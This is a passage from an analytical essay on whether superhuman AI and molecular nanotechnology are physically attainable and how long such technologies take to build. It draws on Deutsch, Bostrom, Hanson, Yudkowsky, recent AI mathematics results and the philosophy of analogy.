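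Walsh also doubts that faster computing produces intelligence. He adapts a remark by the science fiction author Vernor Vinge, saying that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy objects that nobody has tried training a dog for thousands of years. He adds that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but could do it if it ran faster. The processor comparison works only because somebody has already written a speech-recognition program, which extra speed alone would not produce. The ten-thousandfold speed advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares calculate for machines likewise helps only if a suitable program already exists.

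Muehlhauser argues in *Plenty of Room Above Us* that human ability "is not a natural plateau". He says Einstein may seem vastly more intelligent than a village idiot, but that this difference is tiny compared with the one between the village idiot and a mouse. The comparison is a good reason to think human abilities fall within a narrow band, but it does not show how far intelligence can exceed the human level.

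His point about evolution is stronger, because constraints such as the size of the birth canal have no apparent connection with how intelligent anything can be. He goes further and says that machines could surpass people at technology design or general reasoning by as much as they have at arithmetic. But their lead in arithmetic doesn't show how large a lead is possible in these other tasks, because each may have a different ceiling.

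### Deutsch on universal minds

The physicist David Deutsch accepts the kind of reasoning that supports molecular nanotechnology but resists extending it to superhuman minds. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of physics do not forbid, given the right knowledge. If a change remained impossible no matter what people knew, that impossibility would be a regularity of nature, and therefore itself a law of physics. On this view, if no law rules out a molecular factory, people lack only the knowledge to build one.

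But Deutsch also thinks that human minds are already universal. With enough time and memory, he says, a person could understand any explanation that any mind could understand. A machine might think faster than people and remember more, but it could not think in a way that people never could. People could make up the difference in speed and memory by using computers.

The theory of computation partly supports him. Deutsch proposed a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis in 1985, and Fox points out that a person with pen and paper can carry out any program by following its instructions. Given unlimited time, that person could compute anything a machine could. Yampolskiy cites this equivalence as the reason some experts consider the human level special. But a person can follow instructions without understanding what they achieve, so being able to compute everything does not by itself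 mean being able to understand everything.

Assuming unlimited time is also very generous. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations in a second. A person doing one operation every ten seconds would need 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 320 million years, to do as many.

Understanding takes time as well. David Harvey helped discover the fastest method known before 2026 for multiplying very large whole numbers. He spent two weeks working hard to understand an AI-generated paper that improved on that method, with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 answering his questions. He writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026) that by the end he understood only a small fraction of the paper. The model seemed to understand all of it within minutes.

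Harvey was making progress, so his experience is consistent with Deutsch's view. It also shows that this view places little restriction on machines. No person can finish an explanation that takes ten thousand years to read, but a machine that reads ten thousand times as fast could finish it in a year. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well an intellect performs, so a machine could meet his definition through speed and memory alone. If Deutsch is right, people could in principle follow any thought, but machines may still be able to perform far better than people do.

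### Machines larger than people

Another objection is that "more intelligent than people" is too vague to describe any possible machine. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) answers this with an April Fools' Day parody, giving seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human.

One proof is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height, and that any machine will therefore be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. But a cargo ship is larger than a person on all of these measures, and when the difference is big enough, the choice of measure does not matter. Vagueness makes it hard to say exactly when a machine overtakes people, but it does not prevent the machine from doing so.

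The parody is less helpful for thinking about machines that are ahead of people in some ways and behind in others, because measures of size tend to rise together and abilities need not. An object twice as long in every direction, for example, is also eight times as heavy. Garfinkel and colleagues do note that lamp posts already exceed people in a narrow dimension. An AI that was brilliant at proofs and poor at everything else would likewise exceed people only narrowly, while superhuman intelligence requires exceeding them across a broad range of abilities.

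Vagueness also causes real trouble for claims about how much more intelligent a machine could be. Walsh observes that exponential growth in intelligence depends on the scale. If a machine's score after t years is 2ᵗ, it doubles every year. On a logarithmic scale the score is

log₂(2ᵗ) = t,

and it rises by one point a year. Both scales put any two systems in the same order, so people can say that a machine is better than they are at a task without choosing between the scales. They cannot say that it is ten times as intelligent. Engineers can state the gap between permitted and achieved performance for bits per cubic millimetre or operations per joule, because those quantities have units. Intelligence as a whole has no agreed unit, so nobody can express its gap in orders of magnitude.

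Another of the proofs, which resembles Deutsch's argument, is that people have "universal largeness" because they can stand on chairs, climb on each other's shoulders or put on thick sweaters, and human towers have reached 12 metres. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that universality prevents machines from outperforming people. It is less fair to Deutsch, because a sufficiently patient person could carry out any computation, whereas no tower of people will ever be as tall as a mountain.

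The paper also argues that a human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone. This is true of size but not of ability, since a weak chess player who overrules a strong program makes the team worse.

### Believed limits and proven ones

Some apparent limits on computing are believed but not proven. The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into its component frequencies. Computing it directly for N samples takes about N² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, takes about N log N. For a million samples, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion. For the closely related task of multiplying two n-bit numbers, a running time of n log n "was widely believed to be optimal", according to Harvey.

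On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated algorithms that need less computation than this for both tasks. They break a large transform into many small ones and arrange the steps to happen at the same time. In *What AI math is like*, the programmer Vitalik Buterin, writing as vitalik.eth (2026), explains that the computer can then carry out big batches of these steps with slightly less computation than it would need to do them one by one.

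The saving is minute. Harvey gives the new cost of multiplication as n(log n)^(1−ε), where ε is 2⁻¹⁸², or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. For numbers a million bits long, log n is about 20, and the cost falls by a factor of

20^ε ≈ 1 + 5 × 10⁻⁵⁵,

which would not save even one step. Harvey nevertheless considers the improvement enormous. All the progress since 1971 had come from removing factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of log n.

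Seven weeks later, on 24 November, OpenAI proved how far the cost of the Fourier transform can fall. The proof uses the standard linear-circuit model, in which each operation forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. In this model the exact order is N times the square root of log N. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, describes the two halves of the result:

- Any circuit needs at least cN(log N)^(1/2) operations, where c is a constant.
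- For any ε above zero, however small, about N(log N)^(1/2 + ε) operations are enough.

The faster method processes many signals together. A fairly simple polynomial gives exactly the right answer in almost every position, and the algorithm corrects the rest. The lower bound is proved by contradiction. If a smaller circuit existed, the table of numbers that defines the transform could be written as the sum of a highly repetitive table and one that is mostly zeros, and the proof shows that this is impossible. The proof checker Lean has checked both the method and the lower bound.

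For a million samples, the theoretical speedup is the square root of 20, or about 4.5, so Maier estimates that even a perfect implementation would be no more than four or five times faster. The model also ignores the time spent moving data, which is most of the running time in real programs.

Even a proven limit holds only within its model. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that N log N operations are necessary if no constant in the circuit is larger than one in absolute value. His theorem is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the new method, which uses larger constants. A method outside the linear-circuit model might likewise beat the new bound.

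Beliefs about limits can also be too optimistic. Many computer scientists were confident that an algorithm could multiply two n-by-n matrices in little more than n² steps, about the time it takes to write down their entries. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI proved in November that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes 10¹² steps, the best possible method takes 10⁹, and the hoped-for method would have taken 10⁸. Most of the computation in neural networks is matrix multiplication, so the proof limits a kind of software improvement that people had thought possible.

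Disproving a supposed limit on computation sometimes changes nothing in practice. The exponential time hypothesis held that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with the number of variables. In October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that it was false. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Computer scientists call algorithms that help only on impractically large problems "galactic", and vitalik.eth judges that most of the recent AI discoveries are of this kind. For puzzles that would fit in a computer, limits on memory and energy matter far more than the hypothesis did.

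### AI's record to December 2026

Until recently, people who claimed that machines could exceed the best human thinkers had to point to narrow tasks such as chess and arithmetic. Mathematics is a much broader test, and AI systems have improved at it quickly. A few years ago they could not reliably multiply numbers, and in mid-2025 they matched the best secondary-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) calls the leading systems "superhuman" at solving open problems. In the previous few months, AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, had solved dozens of these problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis.

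In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI presented 63 per cent of these results as full solutions, or about 234, which is 6 per cent of the problems posed. Another 27 per cent were special cases. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, so the model mostly built general arguments rather than searching for exceptions. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. The model was therefore doing better than expert mathematicians with a trivial fraction of the world's computing power.

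These results show that mathematical ability has no ceiling at the human level. Specialists had failed for decades to solve some of the problems. Deutsch could reply that people would have solved them eventually, but the machines would still have an advantage in speed.

Models are still worse than people at explaining their work. According to messages that Aaronson quotes, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found the proof so badly written that she could not read it without AI help. Harvey gave up on reading the multiplication papers directly, though he wondered whether human readers were the problem, because the model seemed to follow the exposition perfectly well. The record is also better evidence of how well models solve problems than of how well they choose them, since people selected the 4,000 questions.

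Mathematics may also be especially well suited to machines. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can try many approaches and keep the one that works. Success in mathematics is weaker evidence of ability at tasks where nobody can check an answer quickly, and superhuman intelligence requires an advantage in most fields.

Past progress does not reveal how far above people a ceiling might be. Suppose that some ability x starts at x₀, grows at a rate r, and levels off at a ceiling K, following the usual S-shaped curve:

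x(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K ÷ x₀ − 1)e^(−rt)).

While x is far below K, this is almost exactly x₀e^(rt), which does not contain K. Suppose two abilities start at 1 and at first double every year, but one has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of a million. After five years they are at 31.0 and 32.0, a difference most tests would miss. After ten years they are at 506 and 1,023.

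## Whether permitted technologies get built, and how long it takes

The attainment claim needs a premise that connects what physics permits with what people eventually build. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, calls his version the technological completion conjecture. He suggests that if scientific and technological work does not effectively stop, people will obtain all "important basic capabilities" that some possible technology could provide. He counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

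Bostrom thinks that neglecting a capability usually only delays it. People may reach it by an indirect route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He says his technological completion conjecture could be false if a capability is so difficult that no amount of work would achieve it, or if people could develop it but never do. He also offers a weaker version, in which people obtain most of these capabilities rather than all. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* lists his 2014 book *Superintelligence* among the places where he proposed the conjecture again.

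The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular devices, so it could still be true if nobody ever built a nanofactory but people found another way to make strong, cheap and intricate products. It also has no deadline, so no delay can refute it.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that there is often some way to achieve a concrete feat that physics permits. This claim is easier to test because it is about history. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* they grant that sceptics are often right that a technology is further off than the most enthusiastic optimists believe, but they think sceptics who said "never" have tended to be wrong.

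### Eight ideas and their delays

For each idea in this table, the first date is when somebody gave a theoretical account of it, and the second is when a device first worked.

| Technology | Theory | First working device | Delay in years | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | 1903, Tsiolkovsky | 1944, German V-2 rocket | 41 | Routine |
| Communications satellite in a fixed position | 1945, Clarke | 1964, Syncom 3 | 19 | Routine |
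| General-purpose computer | 1936, Turing | 1948, Manchester | 12 | Everywhere |
| Near-optimal error-correcting code | 1948, Shannon | 1993, turbo codes | 45 | In ordinary mobile phones |
| Controlled fusion with energy gain | 1955, Lawson | 2022, National Ignition Facility | 67 | No power station |
| Quantum computer | 1985, Deutsch | 1998, two quantum bits | 13 | Too small to break ordinary encryption |
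| Space elevator | 1960, Artsutanov | None | 66 so far | No suitable cable |
| Nanofactory | 1981, Drexler | None | 45 so far | Carbon patterns of up to 18 atoms |

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's result is the closest to Drexler's kind of calculation. He showed that a rocket gains a speed of

v ln(m₀ ÷ m₁),

where v is the speed of its exhaust and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after it burns its fuel. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres a second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh 8.5 times as much as the empty one. With gunpowder, at about 1 kilometre a second, it would have to weigh 12,000 times as much. Epoch AI counts 41 years from this work to the first rocket in space. The first satellite reached orbit 13 years after that.

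Alan Turing described a machine that could carry out any computation by reading its instructions from a tape. Twelve years later, a team at Manchester University ran a program stored in an electronic computer's memory. The delay is much longer if counted from the 1830s, when Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical computer that nobody ever completed. In 1991 London's Science Museum finished a simpler calculating engine from his designs of the 1840s, and it worked. By then people had been using electronic computers for decades, so they had general-purpose computing without having built Babbage's machine.

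Claude Shannon's theorem is an unusually clear case of knowing that something is possible without knowing how to do it. He proved that a noisy channel can carry at most

C = B log₂(1 + S ÷ N)

bits a second, where B is the bandwidth and S ÷ N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. At any lower rate, some code makes errors as rare as the user likes. Shannon showed this by averaging over random codes. If the average code is good, at least one must be good, but this gave engineers no code that they could decode in practice. In 1993 Claude Berrou and his colleagues came within about 0.7 decibels of the limit, which means their signal needed some 17 per cent more power than the theoretical minimum.

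Robert Gallager described another excellent family of codes in 1960. Computers were then too slow for the codes to be of much use, and engineers largely forgot them until researchers rediscovered them in the 1990s. This is what Bostrom means by a neglected route becoming easy.

For fusion, the delay depends on what counts as success. John Lawson worked out in 1955 how hot and dense a fuel must be, and for how long, to give out more energy than it takes in. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California put 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a target and got 3.15 megajoules out. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the whole installation returned about 1 per cent of the energy it used. The 67 years in the table run only to the target's energy gain, whereas a power station needs the whole plant to produce more energy than it uses.

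Quantum computers also seem to have arrived quickly if we count the first demonstrations. The machines of 1998 used two quantum bits, enough to show that the principle works. But people mostly want a machine that can run the fast method for breaking common encryption that Peter Shor found in 1994. Such a machine would need error correction that improves as quantum bits are added, which Google reported in December 2024. Yet 32 years after Shor's result, nobody has announced a quantum computer that can break an encryption key of ordinary size.

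The space elevator is a cable that would hang from beyond geostationary orbit to the ground, so that vehicles could climb it. To carry its own weight, the cable must be thicker at geostationary height than at the bottom. For a material of density ρ and strength σ, the ratio of the two cross-sections is

e^(ρΦ ÷ σ),

where Φ, the energy needed to lift a kilogram that far, is about 4.8 × 10⁷ joules after allowing for the Earth's rotation.

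| Material | Strength | Density | Ratio of cross-sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong steel wire | 4 × 10⁹ Pa | 7,900 kg/m³ | more than 10⁴¹ |
| Strong carbon fibre | 7 × 10⁹ Pa | 1,800 kg/m³ | about 250,000 |
| Diamond-like solid at the strength given in *Nanosystems* | 5 × 10¹⁰ Pa | 3,500 kg/m³ | about 30 |

A twofold safety margin would raise the last figure to about 900, which is still conceivable. Physics therefore permits the elevator, but it can't be built until a suitable material is available, and making that material might require something like molecular manufacturing.

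The projects with the shortest delays in the table used parts that already existed. The Manchester team stored its program on cathode-ray tubes, which engineers knew well from radar, and Clarke's satellites went up on rockets that governments had developed for other reasons. Fusion and the elevator each needed something that nobody could make. A nanofactory needs arms, bearings, motors, conveyors and a set of working reactions. Of these, laboratories in 2026 have only a few of the reactions. If this pattern holds, the delay will probably be long.

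### The ideas that nobody lists

Most of the table's entries are famous successes, which writers remember, while most abandoned ideas leave little trace. Suppose engineers propose 100 machines that physics permits and eventually build 20. If later writers remember all 20 successes but only 4 of the 80 failures, the success rate will look like 83 per cent (20 of 24) instead of 20 per cent.

People who foresaw technologies that were later built often also imagined ones that were not. Those who cite Tsiolkovsky's foresight about rockets and Clarke's about satellites rarely mention that both men also wrote about reaching space by a fixed structure. Tsiolkovsky imagined a tower to geostationary height in 1895, and Clarke wrote a novel about a space elevator in 1979.

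Selection also makes the delays look too short. An idea from 1986 that takes 60 years to build won't appear in a list of completed cases until 2046. The six completed delays in the table have a median of 30 years, which excludes all ideas that haven't been built yet.

Epoch AI thinks the overall record of futurists' forecasts "really doesn't look so bad", and points out that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting when it will arrive. That is reasonable, but a proper test of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim would need a list of physically permitted feats, drawn up in advance, that keeps the ones nobody has achieved.

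### Hanson on competition

A machine that works may still be worse than the alternatives. *One NanoDream, Deconstructed* (Hanson, 1996) responds to people on a mailing list who imagined a household device that could take apart ordinary matter, copy any object and replace itself. They expected most people to live off a small plot of land with the help of free designs. Hanson had little doubt that such a device would eventually be possible, but he doubted that most people would live this way. General-purpose devices might be much less efficient than specialised ones, even after counting shipping costs. Free designs might be worse than private ones, and owners might enforce their copyrights. Landowners might owe heavy taxes, and most people might prefer to live in cities. He asked how likely it was that all of the mailing list's assumptions would hold. If there were six independent assumptions,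 each 70 per cent likely, the chance would be about 12 per cent.

In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson compares the economics of factories with that of computers. General-purpose computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors, even though the signal processors did the same work faster, with fewer transistors and less energy. Mass production made general-purpose computers cheap, and writing a program usually cost less than designing a new device. A general-purpose factory would need similar advantages to outweigh the efficiency of specialised ones.

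A simple case shows when it would have them. Suppose a specialised factory costs S to set up and then makes each item for c, while an existing general factory can make the item for a higher cost g. The general factory is cheaper for any run shorter than

S ÷ (g − c).

If S is $10 million, c is $1 and g is $3, the break-even point is five million items. The general factory would be cheaper for spare parts and custom goods but more expensive for drinks cans. Early nanofactories would probably also have to find products that rivals make badly or cannot make.

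Self-copying could change the result, because a factory that builds its own replacement in much less than a year soon becomes very cheap. Hanson accepts that this could give the first owner a large and sudden advantage. This scenario is the last of his five, each of which adds assumptions to the one before, and he considers the milder ones more likely.

Hanson's objection weakens any forecast that a particular machine will exist because physics allows it. It doesn't weaken Drexler's physics, nor does it weaken Bostrom's conjecture, because a rival technology that wins provides the same capability in another way.

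### Four decades without a nanofactory

In 1986 Drexler predicted molecular assemblers within 30 years, according to *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a post about why the prediction failed. Its author thinks Drexler assumed that some government could still run a project like Apollo or the wartime atomic bomb programme, but no government attempted one for assemblers. Private investors also had reasons to stay away, because the work might take 10 to 20 years and the first assemblers would help competitors build better ones.

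Molecular nanotechnology received little funding. Open Philanthropy found that the Foresight Institute had revenue of $814,135 in 2013, and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194. The US government's nanotechnology programme had a budget of more than $1.5 billion for 2015, but it included no focused effort on atomically precise manufacturing. Richard Jones estimated that about $150 million over ten years would significantly enlarge the field. By comparison, the National Ignition Facility cost about $3.5 billion to build.

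The New Atlantis reports that a bill in Congress originally called for a study of molecular manufacturing, with a timeline and research agenda if possible. A late change narrowed the study to "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. The National Research Council's committee still considered molecular manufacturing in 2006, but only briefly.

The lack of a factory is strong evidence against the idea only if a factory would probably exist by now were the idea sound. Suppose someone begins with even odds that engineers could build one with a serious effort. If, given how little anyone spent, there was a 95 per cent chance of having no factory by now even though the idea was sound, the probability that it is sound falls to

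0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49.

If governments had spent tens of billions, and a sound idea would have had only a 30 per cent chance of producing nothing, the same lack of results would lower the probability that the idea is sound to 0.23.

By this reasoning, the absence of a molecular factory is very weak evidence of difficulty, and the experiments people attempted are more informative. The failure of Moriarty's group on diamond is direct evidence of difficulty. CBN's 93 per cent yield on silicon in 2026 is evidence against it, since a new approach overcame an obstacle that had stopped earlier workers. The shortage of money is slight evidence of difficulty, because scientists may have had good reasons to stay away. Open Philanthropy records that Drexler blamed slow progress on disagreement about feasibility and which routes to take, while Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the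 science.

Estimates of progress so far are guesses. In his critique on Overcoming Bias, Hanson thought engineers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way in 27 years and had one to three centuries left. At a steady pace, his percentages imply 63 to 243 more years. Drexler replied that most money labelled "nanotechnology" had gone into materials science, so progress under that label was a poor guide. He added that the largest atomically precise three-dimensional structures had grown from hundreds of atoms to millions since 1986. That is true of soft structures such as folded DNA, but not of the stiff parts described in *Nanosystems*.

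*My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the progress needed for advanced nanotechnology was made in 35 years. It gives the technology a 20 to 70 per cent chance of being feasible and, if feasible, a median arrival date of 2110. At a constant pace the remaining 90 per cent would take 315 years, so the estimate assumes that progress will speed up. The post also guesses that $10 million to $100 million a year now goes to fairly well-directed work, mostly at Zyvex and at Canadian Bank Note, CBN's parent company. If that is right, another decade without much progress would be stronger evidence of difficulty than the last four decades were.

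During a long delay, it is also hard for the people working on a machine to tell whether it is difficult or impossible to build. In the discussion under *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a reader who had worked with scanning tunnelling microscopes for his doctorate said that stray gas and unpredictable clusters of atoms would defeat Drexler's approach. Another reader compared this to an early ironworker being sure that nobody will ever make gears, because iron is lumpy and the only hammers are rocks. The first reader accepted the comparison but said that nobody is guaranteed a moment when the difference becomes clear, so people can spend a very long time fixing "mere engineering problems" in a design that will never work.

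### Whether more intelligence would shorten the delay

All these estimates assume that people do the research. Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superhuman AI would do it far faster, because the problem looks to them "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and they think testing need not take very long. Epoch AI quotes a bolder forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who thinks a large population of superhuman AIs would probably need no more than a year or two to develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light.

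Epoch AI divides that forecast into two claims. The first, which it finds plausible, is that AI systems will improve very quickly once they do all AI research. The second is that enough brilliant workers can build almost anything in a couple of years, a claim few people have examined for any particular technology.

A formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows what is at stake. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project, and a machine thinks s times as fast as people do, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

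1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

With s at 10,000, the results are:

| Share of the project that is thinking | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.99% | about 5,000 |

One commentator sympathetic to Drexler guessed that AI would speed up nanotechnology no more than tenfold, as in the second row. At that speed, a 60-year project would take six years. Finishing it in Cotra's year or two would require thinking to make up at least 97 or 98 per cent of the project. But the formula treats the non-thinking part as fixed, and much of the dispute is about whether a cleverer researcher could shrink it.

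The computational physicist who reviewed the Nanofactory Collaboration in 2023 thought that experiments would be the main obstacle. An AI can play 100,000 games of Go in a minute, but in a laboratory somebody has to order parts, prepare samples, maintain the equipment and find out why the last experiment failed. Theorists had designed tools for building diamond without foreseeing how hard it would be to repair a microscope tip in the laboratory. An AI that relied on human technicians would work at their pace, and to do without them it would first have to get people to build an automated laboratory.

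Simulation can replace some of this work. But an exact description of n interacting particles can take 2ⁿ numbers, even if each has only two possible states. For 300 particles that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which can give different results, as they did for the Collaboration's germanium tool. More thought about the two results would not have shown which was right. Approximations work better on stiff structures, so an AI could probably simulate Drexler's finished parts more reliably than the reactions that make them.

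Existing papers may not contain the missing facts either. Another critic pointed out that laboratories use different equipment and technicians, so their results may fit many accounts of what happens at the nanoscale. A superintelligence might list all those accounts and still not know which was true.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, that a clever researcher can get more from each test. An AI might order one bacterium with the genes to make many drugs, instead of ordering each drug from a laboratory. It might design bacteria that respond to radio signals, so it could run experiments without waiting for technicians. Or it might work out what to do in each of the ten most likely cases and prepare for them all at once.

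Information theory supports part of this reply. Suppose exactly one of a million candidate designs works. A researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 500,000 tests on average. If each test could instead rule out half the remaining candidates, 20 would be enough, because

log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9.

Choosing experiments better could therefore save an enormous amount of work. But with yes-or-no results, no researcher, however intelligent, could be sure of finding the design in fewer than 20 tests. A microscope image carries far more than one bit, so it would lower that number, though not to zero. Real tests seldom divide the possibilities so evenly.

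Running tests in parallel also helps. At 15 minutes per placement, 1,000 trials would take one of CBN's microscopes about ten days, while 1,000 microscopes could finish them in 15 minutes, once someone had built them. But parallel work cannot help when one experiment depends on the result of another. CBN's researchers learned how their first carbon tool failed on bare silicon before they designed its successor, and chemists then had to make the new molecule.

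In a discussion of the 2023 review, one reader gave about even odds that a million superintelligences could develop some very powerful kind of nanofactory within a few years, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it would be diamondoid. He thought they could direct people to do the physical work and build a specialised laboratory in a year or two. The reviewer expected the laboratory alone to take longer, and doubted that the AIs would cooperate or that their helpers would keep the project secret. Both men described their numbers as guesses.

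Epoch AI suggests making such disputes less dependent on guesses about superintelligence by asking what a billion AIs would achieve if each were only as good as the best human experts. If they could build a nanofactory in a few years, much cleverer systems could too. Otherwise, the analysis would at least show which step held them up.

An important unknown for a nanofactory is how many rounds of design and testing have to happen one after another, and nobody has published a credible count. If there are 100, and each new tool takes a month to make and test, the work will take more than eight years even if the thinking takes no time. If an automated laboratory could do each round in a day, the work would take just over three months.

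## How much the nanotechnology case tells us about intelligence

People who draw conclusions about intelligence from nanotechnology are arguing by analogy. They infer that because the two cases are alike in some respects, both have a large gap between the performance physical law permits and the performance achieved so far. Drexler and others have calculated such a gap for molecular machines, and some writers expect one for minds.

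### What makes an analogy strong

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might have life. He noted that, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He was right about these similarities, but he could not show that they were enough to make a planet habitable.

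Some similarities between two things are no evidence that they are alike in other ways. The relation "is the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as" among lines. Swans of the same colour gather in flocks, which gives no reason to expect that lines of the same length will.

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three conditions for a good scientific analogy. The two cases must resemble each other in observable ways, the shared features must be causally connected to the inferred one, and the cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. According to the encyclopedia, these conditions are too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties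 and the thirteenth, but he was right. He wrote "Let the experiment be made", treating the analogy as a reason to test the idea rather than as proof.

Paul Bartha, another philosopher, reduced the conditions to two in 2010. First, the shared features must be clearly connected to the inferred one in the familiar case, whether by a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would break it.

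Geometry provides a clean example. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. For sides a and b, this follows from

ab ≤ ((a + b) ÷ 2)²,

where the two sides are equal only if a = b. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, a mathematician checks whether the proof still works with an extra dimension. It does, because a similar inequality holds for three positive numbers. Applied to the areas of a box's three different faces, it gives

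(abc)² = ab × bc × ca ≤ ((ab + bc + ca) ÷ 3)³.

The right-hand side depends only on the surface area, and the volume reaches this maximum only when the box is a cube.

John Norton doubts that any general rule can separate good analogies from bad ones. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) describes Norton's view that each sound analogy depends on some particular fact about the two cases. Galileo, for example, saw points of light on the Moon just ahead of the advancing sunlight and inferred that the Moon has mountains. He could infer this because light and shadow behave the same way there as on Earth.

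An argument from nanotechnology to intelligence needs a fact of this kind. It isn't enough that both must obey physical law, because so must technologies that are already close to their physical limits. Turbo codes, for example, need only about 17 per cent more power than Shannon's theoretical minimum. A natural example isn't enough either, because some natural machines, such as ATP synthase, already waste very little energy.

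### Hanson and Yudkowsky on abstractions

In November 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about how to choose comparisons, as part of a long debate about how suddenly AI might improve. Hanson had compared the arrival of AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Yudkowsky thought these events were too unlike AI to be a guide.

In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), Hanson replied that every comparison leaves out some details, and that which details matter depends on the purpose. A hammer and a mask may have similar textures and colours, a similarity that is superficial to someone working out how hard a hammer is to carry but important to someone choosing wall decorations. To him, an analogy is bad if its chosen features give too little insight into the question at hand. He thought his own features were good because they came from research on economic growth, which thousands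 of people had tested over decades.

*Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky's reply the next day, argued that one should ask where the chosen features come from. A person might predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people. A biochemist who had never seen anyone drink hemlock could make the same prediction by working out how a chemical in it would disrupt the junctions between Socrates's nerves and muscles. Yudkowsky also pointed out that Hanson had listed only volume and mass as what makes a tool awkward to carry. A thin ten-foot pin has little of either, but people notice that shape matters as soon as they imagine packing it.

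In a comment under Hanson's post, Yudkowsky added that causal reasoning can handle unprecedented things as long as they consist of familiar parts in a new arrangement. Drexler's calculations use this kind of reasoning. Nobody has seen a diamond gear a few nanometres wide, but chemists know a great deal about carbon and hydrogen atoms. Computers also consist of familiar parts, and an engineer can calculate how fast a transistor switches, but nobody can calculate from transistors how good a machine's best ideas would be.

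The argument that intelligence has a gap because nanotechnology has one therefore resembles the first prediction about Socrates, and it fails Yudkowsky's own test. It also fails Hanson's. The description "a technology limited by physical law" helps us decide whether something is forbidden, but it leaves out the details that determine how far away the limit is.

One reader of the exchange thought the real problem was how much each man believed he knew about the mechanics of what he was analysing. The analogy with intelligence has much the same problem, since people know far more about how gears work than about how thought works.

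### The two technologies side by side

The mathematician George Pólya called two systems analogous if they agree in "clearly definable relations of their respective parts", according to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025). The parts of a nanofactory, such as bearings and conveyors, have no obvious counterparts in a mind, so the comparison has to treat each technology as a whole.

| Feature | Molecular nanotechnology | Superhuman intelligence |
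|---|---|---|
| Design | Many parts designed and analysed separately; no complete factory | No agreed design |
| Measure of performance | Placements per second, errors per placement, joules per operation | Scores on tasks; no agreed unit overall |
| Research | Slow experiments and little money | Fast experiments and a great deal of money |
| Natural example | Ribosome | Human brain |
| Best result by December 2026 | Patterns of up to 18 carbon atoms | Better than expert mathematicians at many open problems |

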